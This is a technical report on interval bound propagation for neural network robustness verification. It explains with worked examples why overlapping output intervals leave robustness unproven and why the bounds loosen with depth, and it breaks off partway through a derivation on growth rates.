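# Loose interval bounds in neural network verification: why overlapping output intervals leave robustness unproven

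## Robustness of a classifier and the intervals that bound its outputs

Neural network verification studies methods that prove statements about a trained network for every input in some set, whereas ordinary testing can only try inputs one at a time. A network is robust at a given input if no small change to that input alters its answer. Interval bound propagation (IBP) tries to prove robustness with very little computation. It starts with a range of possible values for each number in the input, then computes ranges for the numbers in each layer, ending with one range per possible answer. If the range for the correct answer lies wholly above all the others, this proves robustness. If the ranges overlap, robustness remains unproven, and the overlap alone doesn't show whether a harmful change exists.

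### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a list of pixel brightness values and returns a label, such as "panda". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberately chosen change to those values, too small for people to see, can make a network predict almost any label, even though the image still shows the same thing. The paper named such altered inputs adversarial examples.

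The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph without changing any pixel by more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image encoding. Such an encoding has 256 brightness levels, so the literature measures changes in multiples of 1/255 of the full range.

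Goodfellow and colleagues explain that small changes to a neuron's inputs can add up to a large effect. The neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and this sum increases if each input moves slightly in the direction given by the sign of its weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 inputs. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and each input moves by 2/255, the sum increases by about 2.4, although each input contributes less than 0.001 on average. Even a linear classifier is therefore vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and changing each pixel by at most 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised the error rate to 99%.

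The effect also occurs in untrained networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in a convolutional network with random weights, one short step along the gradient flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and changes measured by Euclidean length, so it does not carry over directly to the trained networks and per-pixel limits that matter for IBP.

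### Robustness as a statement about a whole box

A classifier does not produce its label directly. Its last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit, and the label is the class with the highest logit. Write f(x) for the list of logits at input x, and y for the correct class. The margin against a rival class j is the difference

f(x)_y − f(x)_j.

The network classifies x correctly when every margin is positive.

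The perturbation box around x is the set of inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most a fixed number ε. The box is a square if x has two coordinates and a 3,072-dimensional cube if x has 3,072. The network is robust at x if every margin is positive at every point in the box. An attack is a point in the box that the network mislabels, or a procedure that searches for one.

There are too many allowed inputs to check one by one. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) considered one image of the digit 8 in which only the 84 brightest pixels may change, and only by getting brighter. With 64-bit numbers, even these limits allow more than 10^1154 different images.

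Failing to find an attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, because a proof must also cover the points that the search did not visit. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step to increase the classifier's error and moves it back into the box whenever a step takes it outside. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave an example with a small network, an image of an 8 and ε = 0.1. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still labelled the worst image it found an 8. An exhaustive search then found another image in the same box that the network labelled a 2.

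### The propagation rules

Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers every input whose coordinates are each within ε of those of x by computing with intervals. An interval has a lower end l and an upper end u, or equivalently a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2. At the input, the centre is x and every radius is ε.

Most classifiers alternate between two kinds of operation, and each needs its own rule. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. If the input has centre μ and radius r, then the output has

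centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its rule is to apply the function to both ends, so that [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule serves for any activation function that never decreases, such as tanh or the sigmoid.

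A toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes illustrates the rules. Let x = (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.1. Before the ReLU, the first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3. Their values after the ReLU are h₁ and h₂. The logit of the correct class, A, is 2h₁ − h₂, and the logit of the other class, B, is 0.5h₁ + h₂.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
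| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.1 | [0.5, 0.7] |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.1 | [0.3, 0.5] |
| First neuron before ReLU | 1.0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| Second neuron before ReLU | 0.1 | 0.3 | [−0.2, 0.4] |
| h₁ | 1.0 | 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |
| Logit of A | 1.8 | 0.6 | [1.2, 2.4] |
| Logit of B | 0.7 | 0.3 | [0.4, 1.0] |

The second neuron has weights 1 and −2, so its interval has radius 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. The minus sign affects the centre but not the radius, because an input that can move up or down can raise or lower the sum whatever the sign of its weight. The ReLU then cuts off the negative part of the interval, which shifts the centre from 0.1 to 0.2.

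At the output, A never falls below 1.2 and B never rises above 1.0. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 everywhere in the box, so the toy network is robust at x.

Gowal and colleagues get a tighter lower bound on the margin from the same intervals by folding the subtraction of the two logits into the last layer, instead of bounding each logit separately and then subtracting. The margin is then a single affine function of the hidden neurons, 1.5h₁ − 2h₂, with centre 1.1 and radius 0.7, so its lower bound is 0.4. Positive IBP lower bounds on all of an input's margins form an interval certificate. The true minimum of this margin over the box is 0.7, at the corner (0.7, 0.3), so even the tighter bound is loose, and in deep networks the bounds can be far too wide.

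*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) writes the rules with the ends of the intervals instead of centres and radii. To get the lower end of an output, it pairs each positive weight with the lower end of its input and each negative weight with the upper end. For the second neuron this gives 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, as in the table. The answers agree, but the version with centres needs two matrix multiplications per layer and the version with ends needs four. With centres and radii, a full IBP pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice on an ordinary input, and the resulting bounds cover infinitely many inputs.

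### Why the intervals always contain the true outputs

If each coordinate z_j of a point z lies within r_j of the centre μ_j, then output i of an affine layer differs from its own centre by the sum of W_ij(z_j − μ_j) over all inputs j. Each term is at most |W_ij| r_j in absolute value, so the sum is at most the i-th entry of |W|r in absolute value, and the output lies inside the computed interval. ReLU never decreases, so it maps any value between l and u to a value between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u).

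The rest follows by going through the layers in order. The input intervals contain every point of the perturbation box, by construction. If the intervals at one layer contain every value that the box can produce there, so do the intervals at the next, and eventually the logits or the margins lie inside theirs too. Nothing in this depends on how the network came by its weights, or on whether the intervals are narrow. (It does assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds, so a strict implementation rounds lower ends down and upper ends up.)

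Each output interval of a single affine layer is exact, meaning that it contains every possible output of its neuron and the neuron reaches both ends. For example, the second neuron's lower bound, −0.2, is its value at the input (0.5, 0.5). A weighted sum reaches its lower bound when every input with a positive weight is at its minimum and every input with a negative weight is at its maximum, and it reaches its upper bound when these are reversed. Goodfellow and colleagues shift inputs in the same way to attack a linear classifier, so the best attack on a single weighted sum reaches the bound.

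*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification algorithm as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. IBP is sound, by the argument above, but it is not complete, because a robust input can have a margin whose IBP lower bound is negative. Given enough time, a complete method always determines whether an input is robust. However, deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, and the complete methods in use can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This report calls an input unproven if a sound method has found no proof that it is robust, whether it is in fact robust or attackable.

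### Where the method comes from

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks. The American mathematician Ramon Moore set it out in his 1966 book *Interval Analysis*, and it was usually used to track rounding and measurement errors. If the input ranges contain the true quantities, the output range is guaranteed to contain the true result. Mathematicians have since used it in proofs, including Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres.

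Interval bounds reached neural networks through program analysis. Abstract interpretation proves things about a program without running it on every input. It runs the program on a shape that contains all the inputs of interest, and ensures at each step that the new shape contains everything the program could have produced. Gehr and colleagues applied this method to neural networks. They proved that sound rules for individual layers combine into a sound rule for the whole network, whatever family of shapes is used, and their analyser handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is this method with boxes, one of the families the analyser offered. Boxes need little computation but are imprecise, and the analyser could prove substantially more properties with zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that can have slanted sides.

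Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, computed the bounds during training, so that a network could learn to be provably robust as well as accurate. Gowal and colleagues then argued for using plain boxes, a method they called interval bound propagation (IBP), and published a peer-reviewed version as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (2019). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for training provably robust networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, build on interval methods that bound a whole training run to put a limit on how much swapping a few training examples can change the resulting network.

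### Certified accuracy

A certificate covers only one input, so researchers describe a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a stated method proves robust at a stated ε. Some papers instead report the verified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. The method is part of the definition because the same network can score differently under different verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier can prove robustness for every input that IBP can, and possibly for others that IBP leaves unproven.

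In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report results for networks trained with the help of interval bounds and then checked with a complete verifier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network classified 98.5% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 94.0% at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of colour photographs, the best certified accuracy they list at ε = 2/255 is 64.5%, from a network that classified 79.9% of the images correctly. At ε = 8/255, certified accuracy is about 35%.

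The gap of about 15 percentage points in the 2/255 result consists of images that the network labels correctly but that the verifier did not prove robust. Some may be open to attack. Others may be robust but require too much computation to prove so. Kaulen and colleagues note that a complete verifier often cannot settle hard cases with a reasonable amount of computation.

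## What overlapping output intervals do and do not show

Suppose IBP returns the interval [0.3, 0.4] for the logit of the correct class and [0.1, 0.2] for its only rival. The correct class then scores at least 0.3 everywhere in the perturbation box and the rival at most 0.2, so the network is robust at that input. If the correct class had the interval [0.15, 0.4] instead, the intervals would overlap between 0.15 and 0.2, and the proof would fail. Both examples come from the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), which calls the comparison a one-sided check because separated intervals prove robustness but overlapping intervals don't disprove it.

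With more than two classes, the check compares the correct class with each rival. It rules out a rival if the rival's upper bound is below the correct class's lower bound. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states the same condition. The rivals' intervals may overlap one another. Each comparison is also valid regardless of the others. If the interval for "1" lies below the interval for "8", then no change within the box makes the network call this 8 a 1, even if the label "3" remains possible.

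If an attack exists, another class scores at least as high as the correct class at some point in the box. Both scores lie inside their intervals, so the intervals overlap. A robust input can also have overlapping intervals.

### Combinations that no input produces

The output intervals, one per logit, form a box in logit space that contains every combination of values they allow. An overlap means that at least one of these combinations puts a rival ahead. In the example above, one such combination is 0.15 for the correct class and 0.2 for the rival. The intervals alone don't show whether any input produces this combination.

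The textbook illustrates the gap with a network that has one input x and two outputs, both equal to ReLU(x). As x runs from 0 to 1, the outputs are always equal, so the true outputs form the diagonal of a square. IBP returns [0, 1] for each output, which allows the whole square, including the corner where one output is 0 and the other is 1. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, explains that, in general, plain intervals do not track correlations between coordinates.

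### Two networks with the same intervals

A pair of networks shows that this isn't a matter of reading the intervals more cleverly. Both have a single input x. The clean input is 0 and ε is 1, so the perturbation box is the interval [−1, 1]. Both also have the same hidden layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x).

In both networks the rival's logit is always 1. They differ only in how they compute the logit of the correct class.

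| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of the correct class | h₁ + h₂ | 2h₁ |
| The same logit in terms of x, for x in [−1, 1] | 2 | 2x + 2 |
| Its value at the clean input | 2 | 2 |
| Its IBP interval | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| Its true range | 2 only | [0, 4] |
| Status of the clean input | robust | attackable |

In network A, h₁ increases by exactly as much as h₂ decreases, so their sum is always 2 and the correct logit always exceeds the rival's by 1. IBP misses this cancellation because it lets h₁ and h₂ vary independently over [0, 2]. In network B, the correct logit falls to 0 at x = −1, and the rival's logit is higher at every x below −0.5, which is a quarter of the box.

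Networks A and B have the same output intervals, [0, 4] and [1, 1], so any rule that classifies the input as robust or attackable from these intervals must give the same verdict for both networks, and that verdict is wrong for one of them. Adding the clean logits doesn't help, because they are 2 and 1 in both networks. Adding the hidden neurons' intervals doesn't help either, because the networks share the hidden layer. A rule using only this information must leave the case undecided if it is never to be wrong.

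### The size of the overlap

The size of the overlap is not a reliable guide to whether a network is robust, as two more networks with the same hidden layer show. The overlap here is the rival's upper bound minus the correct class's lower bound, which is 1 for networks A and B. If the correct logit is 100h₁ + 100h₂ − 198, it still equals 2 everywhere in the box, so the network is as robust as network A, but the logit's IBP interval is [−198, 202] and the overlap is 199. If the correct logit is 1.01h₁ + 0.99, the interval is [0.99, 3.01] and the overlap is only 0.01, but the network is not robust, because at x = −1 the correct logit is 0.99, which is below the rival's.

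A computed interval can be mostly slack in practice too. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) measured this in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, using a network trained to control a system by choosing actions. They ran the network on ten million inputs from one region and estimated that an output varied within a range about 0.0091 wide. For the same region, Neurify, a verification tool that uses a refined form of interval analysis, returned a range 11 wide, about 1,200 times too wide. If two outputs of that network had overlapping computed ranges, you could infer almost nothing about the outputs themselves from the amount of overlap.

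Corsi and colleagues proposed estimating the range from a small sample of inputs instead. With 20 inputs they got a width of 0.0063, which is much closer to the true width but too narrow. Sampling speeds up the comparison of trained models, which was their purpose, but the result is no longer a proof. A sampled range lies inside the true one, so two sampled ranges can be separate even when an unsampled input reverses the order of the outputs.

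Even when output intervals overlap, the bounds limit how far a rival class can get ahead. If IBP's lower bound on a margin is −0.01, no input in the box puts that rival ahead by more than 0.01. This worst-case guarantee may be useful for some purposes, but it doesn't show whether any input in the box puts the rival ahead at all.

### Proved, unproven and refuted

An input is proved if a sound method has shown it to be robust, refuted if someone has found an attack on it, and unproven otherwise. A tighter method may later prove an unproven input robust, or an attack may refute it.

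Intervals computed over the whole perturbation box can never disprove robustness at an input that the network classifies correctly. The clean input x is in the perturbation box, so the output box contains its logits, for which the correct class wins. At worst, IBP returns a box that also contains combinations of logits for which the correct class loses, as it does for networks A and B. If the network misclassifies x, then x is already an attack, and no intervals are needed to disprove robustness.

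We could refute robustness if we also knew that some input reaches a computed bound. A linear classifier's margin always reaches its lower bound, so a negative bound means an attack exists. Network B could be settled in the same way, because its correct logit depends only on h₁, which does reach 0. But this requires an argument about the weights, not just the interval [0, 4].

Interval bounds can also disprove robustness at x by using a smaller box that does not contain x. On the part of the perturbation box from −1 to −0.75, h₁ lies in [0, 0.25], so network B's correct logit lies in [0, 0.5], below the rival's 1. Every point in this sub-box is therefore an attack on network B. For network A, h₁ lies in [0, 0.25] and h₂ in [1.75, 2], so the correct logit lies in [1.75, 2.25] and the correct class wins throughout the sub-box. The bounds therefore distinguish the two networks on this sub-box,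 although they did not on the full box.

A single refuted sub-box is enough to refute the input, but proving robustness requires every sub-box to pass, as Corsi and colleagues note. They keep dividing the input region until the intervals on each piece are conclusive, then report the share of the region that violates the property as a "violation rate". For network B, this rate would be 25%. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ProVe, a tool that repeatedly splits an input domain to sort it into safe and unsafe regions, and stops at a preset precision if it hasn't found an answer. An ordinary attack tests a single point, which is a sub-box of zero width. On such a box, interval arithmetic amounts to running the network once, and the result is exact apart from rounding.

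In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, an annual contest between verification tools, a tool earns 10 points for correctly proving a property or correctly reporting a violation. It gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool that guessed whenever its bounds overlapped would therefore gain points on average only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses were right.

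When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a concrete input, which the organisers run through the network themselves. They made this check stricter for 2026. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove the original property while another produced an input just outside the permitted set, and both could count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly in the permitted set. If the output amounts to a violation only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases extremely close to the boundary can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

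The terms for verification results can be misleading. The online guide *Soundness and Completeness* lists "Unknown means unsafe" as a misconception, but its formal definition allows a verifier only two answers, true and false, so "false" from an incomplete method means only that the method found no proof. "False positive" is more confusing because its meaning varies between sources. In *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), it means that the analysis fails to verify a property that holds. In the guide, it means that a verifier declares an unsafe network safe. IBP often fails to verify robust inputs but never certifies an attackable one, so it produces many false positives in the first sense and none in the second.

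### Comparing two ranges and bounding the margin

The tests so far have bounded the two logits separately and then compared the ranges. A stronger test folds the subtraction of one logit from the other into the last layer, which Gowal and colleagues call elision of the last layer.

Bounding the margin after elision can prove robustness when comparing the logits' ranges cannot. Let h be a hidden neuron that takes every value in [0, 2], and let the correct logit be h + 1 and the rival's logit h. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [0, 2], overlap, so comparing them does not prove robustness. But the margin is always (h + 1) − h = 1. Elision subtracts the weights on h before computing bounds, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. The computed interval for the margin is therefore [1, 1], and the input is proved robust.

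How much elision gains can be worked out neuron by neuron. Suppose a hidden neuron has radius r, weight a in the correct logit and weight b in the rival's. Separate ranges lower the bound on the margin by

(|a| + |b|) r,

while elision lowers it by

|a − b| r.

If a and b have opposite signs, or one of them is zero, the two amounts are equal. If they have the same sign, the amount with elision is smaller by 2r × min(|a|, |b|). Elision therefore never gives a worse bound, and it helps exactly when a hidden neuron moves both logits in the same direction. In the toy network of the previous section, h₁ has weights 2 and 0.5 and radius 0.2, so elision reduces its amount by 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The weights of h₂ are −1 and 1, so its amount does not change. The reduction for h₁ accounts for the whole improvement in the bound, from 0.2 to 0.4.

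The formula also shows why elision does not help with network A. The rival's logit is constant there, so its weights are zero and elision cannot tighten the interval. The margin is h₁ + h₂ − 1 in network A and 2h₁ − 1 in network B, and IBP gives the interval [−1, 3] for both, so the argument about the two networks applies to margin intervals as well as logit intervals. Elision accounts for what the two logits have in common, but the interval for network A is loose because IBP ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x.

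Zonotopes can avoid this loss because they represent each quantity as a sum of terms that several quantities can share. The textbook gives an example with two outputs, 2 + e₁ and 4 + e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [2, 6], overlap. But subtracting the first output from the second cancels e₁ and leaves 2 + e₂, which lies in [1, 3], so the second output is always larger. Similarly, for network A on the box, h₁ is 1 + e and h₂ is 1 − e for a single shared e, so their sum is exactly 2 and the proof succeeds.

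Gowal and colleagues trained networks with and without elision and found that elision improved verified accuracy slightly but consistently, especially for models of limited capacity. Later work includes elision in its definitions. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) assumes that the last layer and the subtraction of logits form one linear layer, and Kaulen and colleagues describe IBP as a way to get sound lower bounds on differences between logits. An interval certificate also depends on these differences, called margins, so an input can have one even though its logit ranges overlap. When the ranges overlap, the margins have to be computed to determine whether the input is unproven.

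### Exact ranges and loose ranges

A robust input can have overlapping logit ranges for two reasons, which need different remedies. The first is that separate ranges discard the relation between the logits, however accurate each range is. In the example with h + 1 and h, both ranges are exact but still overlap. Corsi and colleagues found the same problem in networks that choose the action with the highest output. Even with perfect bounds, one output can stay below another at every input while its upper bound exceeds the other's lower bound.

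The other reason is that the computed ranges are wider than the true ones. Exact bounds on the margins would remove both problems. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove that a continuous classifier is robust on a closed box if and only if the exact lower bound of every margin is positive. This holds because a continuous margin reaches its minimum somewhere in the box. If that minimum is positive, the margin is positive throughout the box; otherwise, the correct class ties with or loses to another class at the input where the minimum occurs. However, computing exact margin bounds is the hard problem that IBP was meant to avoid.

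Mao and colleagues also illustrate the gap with a small network that has two classes and two inputs, each between −1 and 1. They compute the rival's logit minus the correct one, which must stay below zero for the network to be robust. Its true maximum over these inputs is −0.3, so the correct class always leads by at least 0.3. The upper bound from IBP is 0.6, which does not rule out an input where the rival leads by 0.6, though no such input exists. The optimal box, the smallest axis-aligned box that contains all the true outputs, is enough to prove robustness here, so the failure comes entirely from the extra width IBP adds as it propagates bounds through the layers.

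*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives another example. The network has one input and one output, and the sign of the output is the label. Interval arithmetic gives the same output interval, [−1, 1], for three neighbouring input ranges, [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The network is robust, but because the interval is centred on zero, it doesn't indicate which label the network gives or whether the label can change.

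### How far an overlap should raise suspicion

An input with overlapping intervals should be somewhat more likely to be attackable, since every attackable input has them and only some robust ones do. How much more likely depends on how often the method fails on robust inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that a network labels 100 images correctly, of which 60 are robust and 40 attackable. If IBP proves only 3 of the 60 robust, 97 images remain unproven and 41% of them are attackable, barely more than the 40% in the whole set. If IBP proves 57 of the 60, only 43 images remain, and 93% of those are attackable.

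Networks trained in the ordinary way resemble the case with 3 proofs. Mirman and colleagues report that for such networks, verification succeeds on only a small percentage of the images that are not open to attack. An overlap in one of these networks is therefore almost no evidence that an attack exists. It is stronger evidence in a network trained to keep its intervals narrow, but it still doesn't show which of the unproven images can be attacked.

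## Why the intervals widen from layer to layer

The output intervals of a single affine layer are exact, but the bounds on a deep network can be far too wide. The extra width appears when one layer's intervals become the next layer's input.

### Dependency and wrapping

The simplest example is x − x, where x lies in [−1, 1]. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−2, 2] because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent, as IBP did with h₁ and h₂ in network A of the previous section. This is called the dependency problem. The subtraction rule itself is correct, since [−2, 2] is the exact range of x − y when x and y vary independently over [−1, 1].

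The excess can be larger when quantities share several variables. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, add 1 + x + 2y to 1 − x − 2y + z, where each variable lies in [−1, 1]. The sum is always in [1, 3], but interval arithmetic returns [−5, 9], seven times as wide.

Interval arithmetic returns the exact range of a continuous expression if each variable appears only once. Networks repeat their variables many times. When the first layer has 500 fully connected neurons, for example, every input appears 500 times.

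The same loss can be shown geometrically, where it is called the wrapping effect. If an upright square of radius 1 centred on the origin is rotated by 45°, its corners lie on the axes at distance √2, so the smallest upright box around it has radius √2. A second 45° rotation brings the square back to an upright position with radius 1. But IBP rotates the box instead of the square, and the smallest upright box around the result has radius 2.

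| Rotations by 45° | Radius of the smallest upright box | Radius of the IBP box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

Eight rotations make a full turn and return every point to where it started, but the IBP box ends up 16 times too large. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, uses this rotation to show that computed boxes can grow exponentially even when the system they enclose is stable. Mathematicians noticed the problem in the early 1960s, when interval methods were new, and it gave those methods a lasting reputation for exponential overestimates.

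The size of the excess depends on how the calculation splits the map into steps. One rotation by an angle θ between 0° and 90° multiplies the IBP radius by cos θ + sin θ. A full turn returns every point to where it started. Splitting it into four 90° rotations leaves the radius unchanged, but eight 45° rotations multiply the radius by 16, and 360 rotations of 1° multiply it by about 480.

In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) classifies wrapping as a special kind of dependence that comes from long chains of nested operations on a few variables. A deep network is such a chain, and *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same effect in neural networks, where IBP's boxes become looser with depth because they ignore the relations between neurons.

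A box can also lose a relation before the first layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. If the receiver misjudges the signal's phase, every received symbol turns by the same unknown angle. Giving each coordinate its own interval also includes signals whose symbols turn by different angles, which this error can't produce. Le and colleagues instead wrote the rotation as an extra first layer with only two uncertain numbers. For phase errors of up to 10°, this let them certify 192 safe cases instead of 19, with the same kind of training. Their bounding method is tighter than IBP, but a tighter method can't restore a relation that the input box leaves out.

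### Where the absolute values go

For linear layers, the excess has an exact formula. Consider two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no ReLU between them. Biases shift the centres and leave the radii alone, so they don't matter here. Let ε stand for the vector of input radii. IBP gives the hidden layer the radius |W₁|ε and the output the radius |W₂||W₁|ε. But two linear layers in a row amount to a single layer with the matrix W₂W₁, and for a single layer the rule is exact. So

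true radius = |W₂W₁|ε, and IBP radius = |W₂||W₁|ε.

Mao and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any number of linear layers. The widths of the optimal box come from multiplying all the weight matrices and then removing the minus signs from the product's entries, whereas IBP removes the minus signs from each matrix before multiplying. Both boxes have the same centre.

To see what this does, follow one input to one output. The input reaches hidden neuron k through a weight aₖ, and that neuron reaches the output through a weight bₖ. The product aₖbₖ is the effect along this path. The input's contribution to the output radius is then

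|Σ aₖbₖ| ε in the optimal box, and Σ |aₖbₖ| ε in the IBP box,

with both sums running over the hidden neurons. Products of opposite sign cancel in the first sum and add up in the second.

For example, let h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be h₁ + h₂. The output equals 2x₁, so its true radius is 2ε. The input x₂ reaches the output along two paths whose weight products, 1 and −1, cancel. IBP adds the absolute values of the products instead, so it gets a radius of 4ε.

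Tightness is the radius of the optimal box divided by the radius of the IBP box. It is 0.5 in this example and 1/16 after the eight rotations. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means nearly all of the computed width is excess.

In a purely linear network, you could avoid the excess by multiplying the matrices before computing any bounds. Neumaier measures the depth of a calculation after merging linear operations into single steps, so a linear network of any length counts as one layer. A ReLU between two layers prevents this merging if it may switch on or off within the box, because the matrix that describes the network can then differ from one part of the box to another.

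### When layer-by-layer bounds are exact

The two sums agree only if no terms cancel. Mao and colleagues show that a two-layer linear network has exact IBP bounds on every input box if and only if, for each input and each output, the products aₖbₖ are all at least zero or all at most zero.

Networks whose weights are all non-negative meet the condition, but they perform poorly. Negative weights are allowed as long as the weight products along all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If h₁ = x and h₂ = −x, then the output h₁ − h₂ has path products 1 and 1, and IBP is exact. The output h₁ + h₂ has path products 1 and −1, and IBP returns a radius of 2ε even though the output is always zero.

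Random weights almost never satisfy the condition. With n hidden neurons and random signs, all the paths from one input to one output have the same sign with probability 2^(1−n). For ten neurons that is 1 in 512, and the condition must hold for every input-output pair.

Exactness also restricts what the network can compute. Suppose the network has d inputs and d outputs, and neither its weight matrices nor the product W₂W₁ contains zeros. Mao and colleagues show that exactness then leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in W₂W₁ free, for instance those in one row and one column. With ten inputs and ten outputs, 19 signs determine the other 81.

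This is because each hidden neuron must fit the sign pattern by itself. For two inputs and two outputs, the four path products through a given hidden neuron use each of its four weights twice, so their product is a square and therefore positive. An even number of the four path products must then be negative, and under exactness the four entries of W₂W₁ have the same signs as these path products.

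Any two outputs must therefore respond either in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. With three or more classes, there are at least two logits that both rise or both fall whichever pixel you brighten. The network can then separate those two classes only by how much each logit changes. Zero weights relax the restriction, since a path through a zero weight has no effect, and further layers tighten it, since more paths have to agree.

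### What an unstable ReLU adds

A ReLU is stable if its input interval lies entirely above zero, in which case it returns its input unchanged, or entirely below zero, in which case it always returns zero. If every ReLU is stable, the network is affine on the whole box, and the linear formula applies once the inactive neurons are removed.

A ReLU is unstable when its input interval contains values on both sides of zero, so the function bends within that interval. IBP passes on only the two ends of the output interval. If the input interval is [−1, 1], the true pairs of input and output lie on a bent line, but IBP allows any input in [−1, 1] to go with any output in [0, 1]. Le and colleagues draw this larger set of pairs as a rectangle.

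This loss of information doesn't loosen the bounds on an output if all paths from each input to that output have the same sign. A ReLU never decreases, so it can block the effect of an input but can't reverse it. Setting every input with positive paths to its minimum and every input with negative paths to its maximum therefore brings each hidden neuron to the end of its interval that IBP uses for the output's lower bound. A single point of the box produces all of these values, so the lower bound is exact, however many ReLUs are unstable. Reversing the choices shows that the upper bound is exact too, and the same argument applies to deeper networks.

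When signs differ, an unstable ReLU can add a conflict that does not exist near the clean input. Let x lie in [−1, 1], with 0 as the clean input, and let the output be

ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 0.5).

The second neuron is off on any small box around x = 0, so only one path is active and IBP is exact. On the full box, the second neuron's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, and the neuron switches on when x drops below −0.5. Its path has the opposite sign to the first neuron's. The true output range is [0.5, 2], but IBP returns [0, 2.5], which gives a tightness of 0.6.

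Exact tightness is very hard to compute for ReLU networks because it requires the optimal box. Mao and colleagues therefore use local tightness, the value that tightness approaches as the perturbation box shrinks to a point. They compute it by fixing each ReLU in its state at the clean input and applying the linear formula. Local tightness doesn't account for unstable ReLUs, so it equals 1 in the example above even though IBP's interval on the full box is too wide.

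Mao and colleagues checked local tightness against the exact tightness of a small convolutional network on MNIST, which they computed with mixed-integer programming, a slow optimisation method. Local tightness was off by at most about 0.5% for ε up to 0.05, the value used in training, and by 2.2% at ε = 0.1. They estimate that about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and perturbation sizes common in the literature. The approximation therefore looks good in that range, though the direct check covers only networks small enough for the exact method.

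### How fast the excess grows

The formula for linear layers makes it possible to calculate typical growth rates for random weights. Krukowski and colleagues do this for random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect space without stretching it. Each row of such a matrix is a random vector of length 1. If the layer has n neurons, a typical entry has a size of about √(2/(πn)), so the n absolute values in a row add up to about

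√(2n/π).

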